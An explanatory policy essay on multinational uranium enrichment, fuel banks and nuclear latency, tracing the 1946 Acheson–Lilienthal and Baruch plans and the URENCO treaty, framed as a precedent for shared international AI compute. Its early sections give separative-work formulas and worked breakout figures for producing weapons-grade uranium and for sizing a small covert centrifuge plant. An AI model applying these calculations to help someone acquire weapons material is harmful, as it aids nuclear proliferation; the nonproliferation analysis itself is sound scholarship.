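# Multinational uranium enrichment and nuclear fuel banks as ways to reduce national weapons latency, and what their record predicts for shared international compute

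## Why a fuel plant is also a step towards a bomb

Multinational uranium enrichment means that several states together own or govern the plants that turn natural uranium into material for reactor fuel. A nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of that material, kept for states whose usual suppliers have cut them off. Governments have proposed arrangements of both kinds since 1946, when a committee in Washington drew up a plan for an international authority to own the most dangerous nuclear activities. A few such arrangements operate today, and they have lately become a reference point for people who want states to share the chips and data centres behind advanced AI. They are meant to let states run reactors without each building its own enrichment plant, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make the explosive core of a bomb.

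### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of an element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in mass. About 0.71% of it is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily and release energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and enrichment raises the share to that level or beyond.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines uranium enriched to less than 20% as low-enriched uranium (LEU). Its safeguards glossary classes LEU as "indirect use" material because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which the agency treats as directly usable in a weapon. Weapons usually contain uranium enriched to 90% or more, though the Hiroshima bomb used about 80%, as Yudin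 notes in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

Every commercial enrichment plant now uses gas centrifuges. The operator feeds uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures, into a tall cylinder spinning at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, leaving slightly enriched gas nearer the centre. One machine processes little gas and enriches it only slightly, so operators connect many in parallel to handle more gas. They then connect these groups, called stages, in series, so that each stage receives slightly richer gas than the one before. Enriched uranium leaves one end of this network, called a cascade, and depleted uranium, called tails, leaves the other.

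The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU), and uses the same unit for a plant's yearly capacity and for the price of its service. Paul Dirac first worked out the underlying idea in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. He gave each quantity of gas a "value" that depends on its mass and its concentration x, and counted a machine's work as the value it adds. The value per kilogram is

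V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

This is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the gas approaches purity in either isotope, which is why depleted tails carry value too. Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed at concentration xF and turns it into a mass P of product at xP and a mass T of tails at xT. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and no uranium-235 disappears either, which fixes the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

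F/P = (xP − xT) / (xF − xT)

The separative work is the value that comes out less the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF)

### One plant, two products

A 1,000-megawatt reactor, a common size, burns about 20 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4.5% uranium-235. If the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves tails at 0.3%, each kilogram of fuel needs 10.2 kg of feed and leaves 9.2 kg of tails. The separative work per kilogram is 2.78 for the product plus 53.21 for the tails minus 49.76 for the feed, or 6.23 SWU, which comes to about 125,000 SWU for the year.

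The natural yardstick for a bomb's worth of material is the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. For HEU it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. By the same formula, producing that uranium takes 193 SWU per kilogram, or roughly 5,400 SWU in all. An operator who starts with reactor-grade LEU and accepts tails as rich as natural uranium needs far less separative work.

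| Task | Feed | Tails | Uranium fed in | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's fuel for one reactor (20 tonnes at 4.5%) | Natural, 0.71% | 0.3% | 204 tonnes | 125,000 SWU |
| One significant quantity at 90% | Natural, 0.71% | 0.3% | 6.1 tonnes | 5,400 SWU |
| One significant quantity at 90% | LEU, 4.5% | 0.71% | 655 kg | 1,300 SWU |

A plant sized to fuel one reactor could thus in principle produce 23 significant quantities a year from natural uranium, or one every 16 days. If it started from a stock of its own LEU, each would take about four days. One year's reload of fuel contains enough LEU for 30 significant quantities.

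These inputs are, if anything, low. *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives 24.3 tonnes at 4.5% and 182,000 SWU for such a reactor, with tails at 0.22%. The association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts a typical year's need at about 140,000 SWU. Plants of those sizes would have enough capacity for 26 to 34 significant quantities. The association also gives 7.9 SWU for a kilogram at 5% with 0.25% tails, which matches the formula's result.

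Plants built for weapons can be much smaller than plants built for fuel. Yudin listed Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta at 15,000 to 20,000 SWU a year and India's at Rattehalli at 4,000 to 10,000, while the plant Iran was then building at Natanz, officially for civilian use, was to have 100,000 to 150,000. Size is therefore a poor guide to purpose, because a plant that is tiny by commercial standards and could barely keep one reactor running is already large by military standards.

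Most of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. Making the 655 kg of LEU in the last row takes about 4,100 of the 5,400 SWU, roughly three-quarters. Yudin quotes a lower share, six-tenths at 3.5% and nine-tenths at 20%, and the formula matches his figures if the operator strips the tails down to 0.3% at every step, which saves LEU but requires more work later. The lower stages take more work because several tonnes of uranium have to pass through them, while only a few hundred kilograms remain to be enriched from 4.5% to 90%.

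These figures are idealised, and a real operator would do worse. Cascades for reactor fuel have few stages with many machines in each, whereas weapons-grade material needs more stages with less gas moving through them. The World Nuclear Association writes that weapons uranium would have to come from plants "specially designed" for it. Yudin sees "no technological barrier" between LEU and HEU, since the equipment is the same. Both can be right, because the centrifuges do not change but the operator has to re-pipe the cascades or run the product through them again in batches, which takes time and reduces efficiency.

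HEU gas is also a long way from being a weapon. A state must turn it into metal, machine it, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the result to a missile or an aircraft. The IAEA estimates that turning HEU compounds into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks, assuming the workshops exist, staff have rehearsed the process, and the rest of the device is ready.

### Latency, breakout and hedging

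Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to make them, usually measured by how quickly it could do so. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that had this capacity at some time between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to build arsenals. They also report preliminary evidence that latent states are less likely to be targets in military disputes, which would give a government a reason to want latency for its own sake. Looser counts have caused confusion. Greenpeace stated in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months, a claim Sagan (2010) calls "clearly misleading".

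Carlson (2022) stresses that a state pursuing enrichment, or reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, the other route to a bomb), does not necessarily mean to make weapons. Hedging means deliberately keeping that capacity as insurance without using it. Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an early treatment of hedging, lists it among the reasons why the dozens of nuclear powers that forecasters feared in the 1960s never appeared. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026) uses "latency" only for capacity that a state accumulates without a weapons plan. It puts such a state more than two years from a bomb, a hedging state more than six months, and a "threshold" state roughly three to six months. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on judging a government's intentions, and two states with identical centrifuges can fall on different sides of it. The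 broader sense of "latency", which covers capacity whatever the intent, is easier to use when comparing enrichment arrangements.

Breakout time is the narrowest of these measures and the one that officials quote most. It is the time from a state's decision to make a bomb until it has enough weapons-grade material for one. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2022), it depends on enrichment capacity and on the mass and uranium-235 content of the feedstock, the same quantities used in the worked example. A state can therefore shorten its breakout time by adding centrifuges, stockpiling LEU, or enriching part of the stockpile further in advance.

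Iran's case shows how much the time needed to produce enough HEU for one weapon can change. In 2013, Iran would have needed two to three months to produce that much HEU and up to a year for the weapon itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. A 2015 agreement that limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium lengthened the time needed for the HEU to one year. After the agreement broke down, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that time as "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

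Such estimates usually assume that the state uses plants the inspectors know about. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, distinguishes this overt breakout from "sneak-out", which is production at a secret plant, and "creep-out", which is a slow build-up at inspected sites that shortens a later breakout. It says that Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. The Congressional Research Service also considers secret plants the more likely route for Iran, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a breakout at a declared plant. Breakout time is therefore a fair measure of what a known plant adds to a state's options, but it does not reliably predict how that state would go about making a bomb.

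### What the treaty permits and what inspectors can detect

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It does not forbid enrichment at any level, though governments still disagree about whether the right covers enrichment. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state could reach the nuclear-weapons threshold without clearly breaking the treaty, and could even cite its cooperation with inspectors as proof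 of good standing.

IAEA safeguards inspectors compare records with measured material, check seals and cameras, and take samples that can reveal enrichment above the declared level. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity from declared stocks and any secret production of weapons-usable material at declared plants. Finding undeclared sites is harder. In the 1990s the agency discovered hidden material and activities in some states that were already under full safeguards. It responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only for states that have accepted the protocol. The five weapon states accept inspections voluntarily, and the agency's findings there cover only selected facilities, according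 to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Timing is the weak point of inspections. The IAEA plans how often to inspect using a detection time, which should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA puts that conversion time at three to twelve months for LEU, but a state with the one-reactor plant in the example could, on paper, do the enriching in four days and the metalwork in a few weeks. The quantity threshold is also lenient. A significant quantity of LEU is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 1.7 tonnes of material at 4.5%, which is two and a half times what the idealised calculation requires. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2006 that verifying enrichment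 plants was "quite difficult" and the conversion time "very short", and he spoke of "virtual nuclear weapons States". Inspectors can raise an alarm, but governments decide how to respond, and they may have very little time.

### What an arrangement can change

Whatever contracts governments sign, a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, but governments can decide who owns the plant, who knows how to build one, where it stands, and whether a given state needs one.

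Shared ownership lets foreign partners see what the plant does and, depending on their voting rights, block changes to it. The World Nuclear Association argues that it brings a level of international scrutiny that is unlikely at a purely national plant. But a plant of 125,000 SWU can make as much HEU when five countries own it as when one does, so joint ownership mainly makes misuse more visible and more politically damaging.

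A state that has learned to make centrifuges can copy a declared plant in secret, because the copy can be small. At the 40 to 100 SWU a year that the association gives for a European centrifuge, producing one significant quantity a year from natural uranium takes something like 54 to 135 machines. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, they would draw about 30 kilowatts. A first-generation design would need many more machines, but they would still fit in a building that satellites could easily miss. The multinational consortia have differed in how far they share centrifuge or other enrichment technology. The partners in URENCO (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) shared their centrifuge knowledge with one another, whereas the foreign shareholders of Eurodif, a plant in France, received enriched uranium but no access to the technology.

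The state that hosts a shared enrichment plant can expel its partners and the inspectors and keep the machines. A shared plant therefore shortens the host's breakout time almost as much as a national one would, at least if the host's own staff can run it. Shareholders elsewhere gain nothing that would help them build a bomb quickly except the low-enriched uranium already delivered to them, which they can't use in a bomb without centrifuges to enrich it further.

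Fuel banks are meant to give governments less reason to build enrichment plants by assuring them of fuel. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in Kazakhstan as a last resort for member states whose supply has failed. Yudin doubted that this would sway many customers, because the commercial market already supplied them reliably, and he thought no multilateral scheme was likely to deter a government committed to getting a bomb. The market has since become less dependable. Russia holds more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, countries are now considering their own enrichment plants as a hedge against supply shocks. Worry about supply gives a government a respectable reason to build the same machines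 it would need to enrich uranium for a weapon.

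## International ownership: the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946

The first plan for taking enrichment out of national hands was also the most sweeping, since no state would have owned an enrichment plant. Some people who want international control of AI still cite it as a model. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. To prepare the American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Acheson sought technical advice from a five-member board chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three company executives,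 Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. In about two months the board wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), which the State Department published that March as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It was meant as a basis for discussion, not a statement of policy.

### Why inspection alone would not be enough

The board first looked for a way to enforce a ban on atomic weapons through inspection, but gave up. Because the same mines and plants serve both fuel and bombs, an inspector at a national plant would have to judge its owners' intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The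 board doubted that able people would want the job, or that any country, including the United States, would tolerate the inspectors.

Inspectors also cannot look for a process they have never heard of. An agency that only policed would soon know less than the people it watched, so the board wanted one that ran plants and did its own research, including research on explosives. The board saw national rivalry as the main problem. If every country kept its own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

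*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only an international agency carry out the dangerous steps. Any mine or enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove a motive. The report called the opening of such a mine a "red light", reasoning that an operation that should not exist is far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits declared enrichment plants, so inspectors have to find misuse or something undeclared before they can raise an alarm.

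The rule establishes what a plant's discovery would mean, but someone still has to find the plant. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, reports that James Conant, the president of Harvard, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the board had put too little emphasis on inspection. Both men sat on Acheson's committee. The board replied, in effect, that a programme running from mine to bomb was too vast to conceal, and that only raw materials needed large-scale inspection.

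### What the Authority would own

The new agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would answer to the United Nations, perhaps to the Security Council. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (a metal from which reactors can also make bomb material) and run the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate all enrichment plants and all reactors that made plutonium, with staff recruited from many countries.

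*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning these into a weapon. It put enrichment "by any methods now known to us" in this category, along with uranium mining, plutonium production and weapons research. It left to nations and companies the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned specially treated fuel. The board thought a complete international monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support.

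Nations would lease their reactor fuel rather than own it. The lease would give the Authority's engineers a reason to visit, and the board expected engineers giving technical advice to learn more than formal inspectors would. The Authority would also approve reactor designs. A licensed power reactor was to have no place where an operator could insert uranium or thorium, which the reactor would turn into new bomb material, and its builders might have to fix the iron or lead parts permanently in position.

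All this would have made the Authority a very large electricity producer. The board estimated that for each kilowatt from a licensed reactor, the dangerous reactors that made its fuel would produce about one more, so roughly half of all nuclear power would come from international plants. The Authority would hand that power to the host country at the plant. The board left many other questions for the treaty negotiations, including how to compensate mine owners, who would pay the initial costs, and who could change which activities counted as safe or dangerous when the science changed.

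### Seizure as a danger signal

The board did not think a treaty or a guard could keep a determined government out of a plant on its own territory, a problem that every later proposal for a shared plant in a distrusted state has also faced. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* allowed for a United Nations guard but expected it to be "little more than a token", and relied on the location of the plants for protection.

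The treaty would include a plan to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations to keep a "strategic balance". Security would determine which countries got a plant, and each host would then choose the site to suit its own economy. If a host later expelled the Authority's staff and seized the plant, other governments would know at once, and the meaning of the act would be clear. They would have similar plants and materials within their own borders, so the seizure would not leave them behind. The board estimated that the seizing state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. Meanwhile, the others could prepare, threaten or attack. Wu quotes a participant in the drafting who imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to take over a factory. The other members would go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft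 would bomb the factory first.

The plan would have made nuclear latency more equal without abolishing it, partly by raising the capacity of states without weapons. In 1946 the United States had the plants and the experience, and the board wanted similar plants in other countries because those countries could not otherwise feel safe. The board admitted that international control would probably speed the end of the American monopoly, though it expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years anyway. The plan would also have given all states warning of a move toward weapons.

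The warning relied on the threat of rearmament. The board wrote that a danger signal would give the United States time to take over the facilities on its soil and prepare for atomic war. Only a country with a plant to take over could make that threat. The board promised security to the "major powers", but did not explain how a small state with a few leased reactors would respond when a large neighbour seized an enrichment plant. Presumably it would have had to rely on the other large states.

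### A year's warning, tested against centrifuges

The board's one-year estimate was based on the technology of 1946. The separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power, and the board thought this would probably always be true of such plants. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* added that this was "not a law of nature", and gas centrifuges have since made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller plants that use less power.

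If the Authority ran the one-reactor plant in the earlier worked example and the host seized it with a year's supply of LEU fuel, enriching that fuel to weapons grade would take about 39,000 SWU. The plant could do this in less than four months, yielding about 30 significant quantities. Even if re-piping and inexperienced staff halved the speed, the host would have material for 30 bombs after about eight months, well under the board's figure of one year.

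Faster production also weakens the strategic balance. The board claimed that a seizure would bring "no immediate tactical advantage", because rivals could do the same. They would need time to decide, however, and the seizing state would be producing in the meantime. A month's delay would matter little if the whole process took a year or more. But in that month the seizing state would get about two significant quantities ahead if it worked from natural uranium, and seven or eight ahead, or one bomb's worth of material every four days, if it worked from LEU.

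Part of the year would remain, because a host that had obeyed the treaty would still have to design a device and build the workshops. It would have done no weapons research, which only the Authority could lawfully do. But a host could also do that work secretly beforehand, in laboratories much smaller than a 1946 enrichment plant. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, made the same reservation in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

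Centrifuges undermine the "red light" more. Separation plants then used so much electricity that the board suggested the Authority monitor national power needs. A survey of power supplies would not detect the roughly 30 kilowatts that the small secret centrifuge plant described earlier would draw. The Authority's ownership of all lawful uranium would still have helped. But such a plant needs only about six tonnes a year, far less than a commercial mine produces, and Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

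### Denaturing and the scientists' correction

The licensed half of the plan depended on "denaturing", or mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element so that it still works in a reactor but works poorly or not at all in a bomb. No ordinary chemical process can separate the two isotopes. For uranium, the added isotope is uranium-238, and the result is essentially LEU. Time magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, although secrecy rules kept the board from explaining how it worked.

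The board was fairly cautious about denaturing. It said that a state could remove the added isotope with a complex installation and considerable skill, and that new discoveries might change this assessment. It estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Many readers still took denaturing for a complete safeguard, so Groves called together leading project scientists to correct them. Twelve people, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed the resulting statement, which the State Department published in a press release in April 1946.

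They wrote that removing the added isotope takes a plant of the same general type as Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only "some months" if the plant already existed. They therefore concluded that it would be unwise to count on denaturing for a delay of as much as a year unless one could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

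That condition was a problem for the plan, because the Authority was going to put enrichment plants in several countries. Each host would have on its territory a plant that could undo the denaturing, and it could seize that plant from the Authority. By the scientists' own figures, denatured stocks would therefore protect the world well against a state with only licensed reactors, but rather poorly against a state that hosted an enrichment plant.

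| Estimate | What the state starts with | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | A seized Authority plant | A year or more for militarily important numbers |
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | Denatured fuel from one power reactor | Two or three years for a small number of weapons |
| State Department scientists | Denatured material, no enrichment plant | One to three years for a significant number |
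| State Department scientists | Denatured material and a working plant | Some months |
| *The Baruch Plan* | A seized Authority plant | 12 months for a bomb, less after secret preparation |
| Worked example | A 125,000 SWU centrifuge plant and 20 tonnes of LEU | Under four months for 30 significant quantities, not yet made into weapons |

Baruch told the United Nations that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Wu went further in 1972, saying that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. That seems too harsh for uranium, because states without enrichment plants still can't use low-enriched reactor fuel in a bomb.

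### A transition that favoured the United States

The Authority could not take over everything at once, and the board held that control of raw materials had to come first. The Authority would survey the world's uranium, start research laboratories, and begin keeping accounts. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left Oak Ridge, the Hanford plutonium reactors, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the American stocks of bombs and bomb material to later negotiation. The board wanted the United States to disclose some theoretical knowledge early, so that other delegations could follow the argument, and to release practical knowledge only as the Authority took over each activity.

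The board had not wanted to write about stages, but according to Wu, Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime scientific research, argued that the United States was demobilising quickly and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. The board's members feared that a schedule written in Washington would look like distrust, but they agreed to write one because they thought somebody else would if they refused. They openly stated that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any point, because plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition. Acheson added in his covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when the Authority opened.

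The same schedule looked quite different from Moscow. Other countries would open their territory to foreign geologists and give up the right to enrich early on, but would get plants of their own only at an unstated later date. If the plan collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have no bomb, foreigners would have surveyed its uranium, and it would face the United States, which would have both plants and weapons. The finished system promised equal latency, but the transition would prolong the inequality.

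### What Baruch changed

President Truman named Baruch the American negotiator in March 1946. Baruch was in his mid-seventies, trusted by Congress, and unwilling to be what he called a "messenger boy" for a report others had written. He surrounded himself mostly with bankers, who, according to Wu, had little common ground with the scientists.

Baruch changed the plan's ownership terms because mining executives lobbied him against international mines and the mining engineer on his team doubted that the board's arrangement would work. He proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control varying from place to place. The Authority would still have managed every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities.

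Baruch's larger change was to add punishment. *The Baruch Plan* lists five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and seizure of an Authority plant, and calls for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. The United Nations Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so Baruch proposed that none of them could veto a penalty for these offences. A year earlier, American officials had insisted on the veto because they would not let the Council send American troops to fight without American consent.

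Acheson and Lilienthal argued against the new clause. They accepted that the plan was only a warning device and thought absolute security was unattainable. Baruch estimated that the plan would give three months to a year of warning, which he considered worth little without a guaranteed response. His worry about time was reasonable, as the centrifuge figures show, but the clause would probably have added little. A UN vote could not have made the other powers fight over a plant the Soviet Union had seized, and a Soviet veto would hardly have stopped them if they had wanted to. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates who praised the speech in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

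### The Soviet reply and the collapse

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and oblige states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, a committee would study how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept international control before the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, gave them up, whereas Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first.

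In July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals in whole or in part. He objected to inspection as a breach of sovereignty, and later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants but proposed almost nothing for undeclared ones, which most delegations by then considered the hardest problem.

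The Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report, which largely followed the American proposals, in December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch then resigned. The Security Council sent the matter back to the commission, which approved a second report in September 1947, with the Soviet Union voting against. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission acknowledged that it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing all three reports. That autumn the General Assembly backed the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by November the Assembly had agreed to suspend the talks.

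### Why the plan failed

Some historians blame Baruch. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had worked on arms control in the State Department, argued that the veto clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", turning a dispute about atomic control into one about the whole post-war settlement. He pointed to a 1947 Soviet amendment, which the Americans did not explore, that would have let the control agency make some decisions by majority vote. Wu blames Baruch for not exploring it, although by her own chronology he had already resigned. The amendment is the best evidence that a softer American line might have achieved something, but it concerned only the agency's daily work. The disputes over ownership, the order of disarmament, and searches for secret plants would have remained even without the veto clause.

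Wu's explanation is that the Americans relied too heavily on a technical design. The board asked what would work, the diplomats treated its answer as settled fact, and hardly anyone asked what the Soviet Union could accept. She reports a suggestion that Washington might have won concessions on foreign inspectors by recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, which would have meant giving up a great deal for an uncertain gain. Joseph Nogee, who studied Soviet policy, gave more weight to Moscow's role. He found that Gromyko had offered a few principles and no real plan, and that Soviet statements on the form of control were deliberately vague.

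Others doubt that either government would have accepted any version. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an online collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That summer Congress forbade any exchange of industrial atomic information with other countries until it had declared international safeguards effective. Wu concludes that all sides would have had to make concessions beyond anything in normal international behaviour.

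This last view fits the evidence best, though the United States never had to decide whether to ratify a treaty. Both governments also had reason to think they could wait. Groves told colleagues that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, and Secretary of State James Byrnes believed that the Russians knew little about the subject. In 1945 Bush and Conant had guessed three or four years, which proved correct. Soviet leaders knew how far their own programme had come, and could expect each year of talks to bring them closer to a bomb.

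## Joint ownership: URENCO and the Treaty of Almelo

No later scheme went as far as the 1946 plan, and the one that lasted longest was far smaller. On 4 March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the gas centrifuge together and sell enrichment through a joint business. That business, URENCO, had a capacity of 17.3 million SWU a year in 2025, second only to Russia's Rosatom with 29.1 million, according to World Nuclear Association figures in *Nuclear Naivety*, a Brawl Street Journal newsletter article. By the earlier estimates of what a reactor needs, URENCO's capacity would fuel roughly 95 to 140 large reactors.

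### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

Until 1970 enrichment was mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a critical history from the Dutch anti-nuclear archive Laka. West European utilities depended on the United States for enriched uranium. In the treaty's preamble, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), the three governments said they expected nuclear power stations to multiply quickly and wanted a large enrichment capacity in Europe to supply them. Each had already made progress with centrifuges separately. By pooling the work, they could share its cost and compete with the American plants as one supplier instead of three small ones.

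Britain and the Netherlands also had an interest in not leaving West Germany to enrich alone, though a treaty preamble was unlikely to mention it. The war had ended only 25 years earlier, and West Germany had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty just the previous November. The Almelo treaty's ban on any partner building its own commercial centrifuge industry fits this motive but doesn't prove it. The order in which the plants opened also fits, although commercial reasons could explain it equally well. The Almelo plant started in 1973 and the German plant, at Gronau, only in 1985, according to *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, an article in the left-wing German daily junge Welt.

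*Was ist Urenco?*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the treaty as the product of West Germany's wish to shape the peaceful use of nuclear technology together with Britain and the Netherlands, as part of its foreign and security policy. A joint company gave Bonn a respectable way to acquire enrichment technology, which its neighbours would have disliked seeing under sole German control.

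### How the treaty works

Under Article I of the treaty, each government, or the companies it nominates, may take an equal stake in the joint enterprises. Britain and the Netherlands each hold a third through state holding companies, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, split the remaining third equally. The company's board runs the business. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises proliferation issues and, according to URENCO's *Governance*, has no role in daily operations.

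Each government has one vote on the Joint Committee, and every decision must be unanimous. Under Article II, the committee makes the final decision on safeguards and secrecy rules, the sites of major plants, the ownership of the joint enterprises, and any export of equipment, material or centrifuge information beyond the three countries. It can also issue binding directives to the enterprises. While the partners were building their first 350 tonnes of separative work a year (350,000 SWU), the committee also had to approve the main contracts. That capacity was enough each year to fuel nearly three reactors or, on paper, to produce 65 significant quantities of HEU.

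A single government can therefore block a new plant, an export or a new shareholder, but it cannot force the others to act, so the veto favours existing arrangements. In 2013 the British government and the two German utilities all wanted to sell their shares. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the Dutch government first preferred to keep the existing owners, then agreed to sell on conditions. It wanted the three governments to be able to dismiss directors and strip shareholders of their votes. The other sellers and the interested buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms. Thirteen years later, ownership is still divided into thirds among the same owners.

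Article III bars each partner from exploiting the centrifuge commercially, or helping anyone else to do so, except through the joint enterprises. A government that wants to start new commercial centrifuge research must first offer it to the consortium, and may go ahead alone only if the consortium does not accept within four months. It must then offer the consortium the results before using them itself. In return, the joint enterprises must do their best to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries. They must fill an order, even if that requires building new capacity, if the customer's side provides whatever money the other partners will not.

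Each partner gave up a separate national industry and received a claim on supply, a share of the plants, access to the technology and a veto. This is much more than a fuel bank offers its users.

Article III covers only commercial exploitation and does not mention enrichment by a government for its own military use. This omission mattered little until 2026.

In the first weapons clause of Article VI, the governments undertake that no information, equipment or nuclear material from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The definition covers any state that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, the cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expressly includes parties to the Almelo treaty. The clause therefore restricts Germany's and the Netherlands' own use of the technology, but not Britain's, because Britain tested its first bomb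 in 1952. The second clause forbids the joint enterprises to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and it also applies in Britain. Neither clause limits the level of enrichment, so neither covers highly enriched uranium for a submarine reactor.

Under Article VII, inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, would apply safeguards in Germany and the Netherlands, while Britain would use its own national accounting. Any obligations to the IAEA applied in addition. The partners' representatives were also to consult and visit one another to check that these procedures worked. Each government could therefore see its partners' arrangements directly, though the inspectors still did the routine checking.

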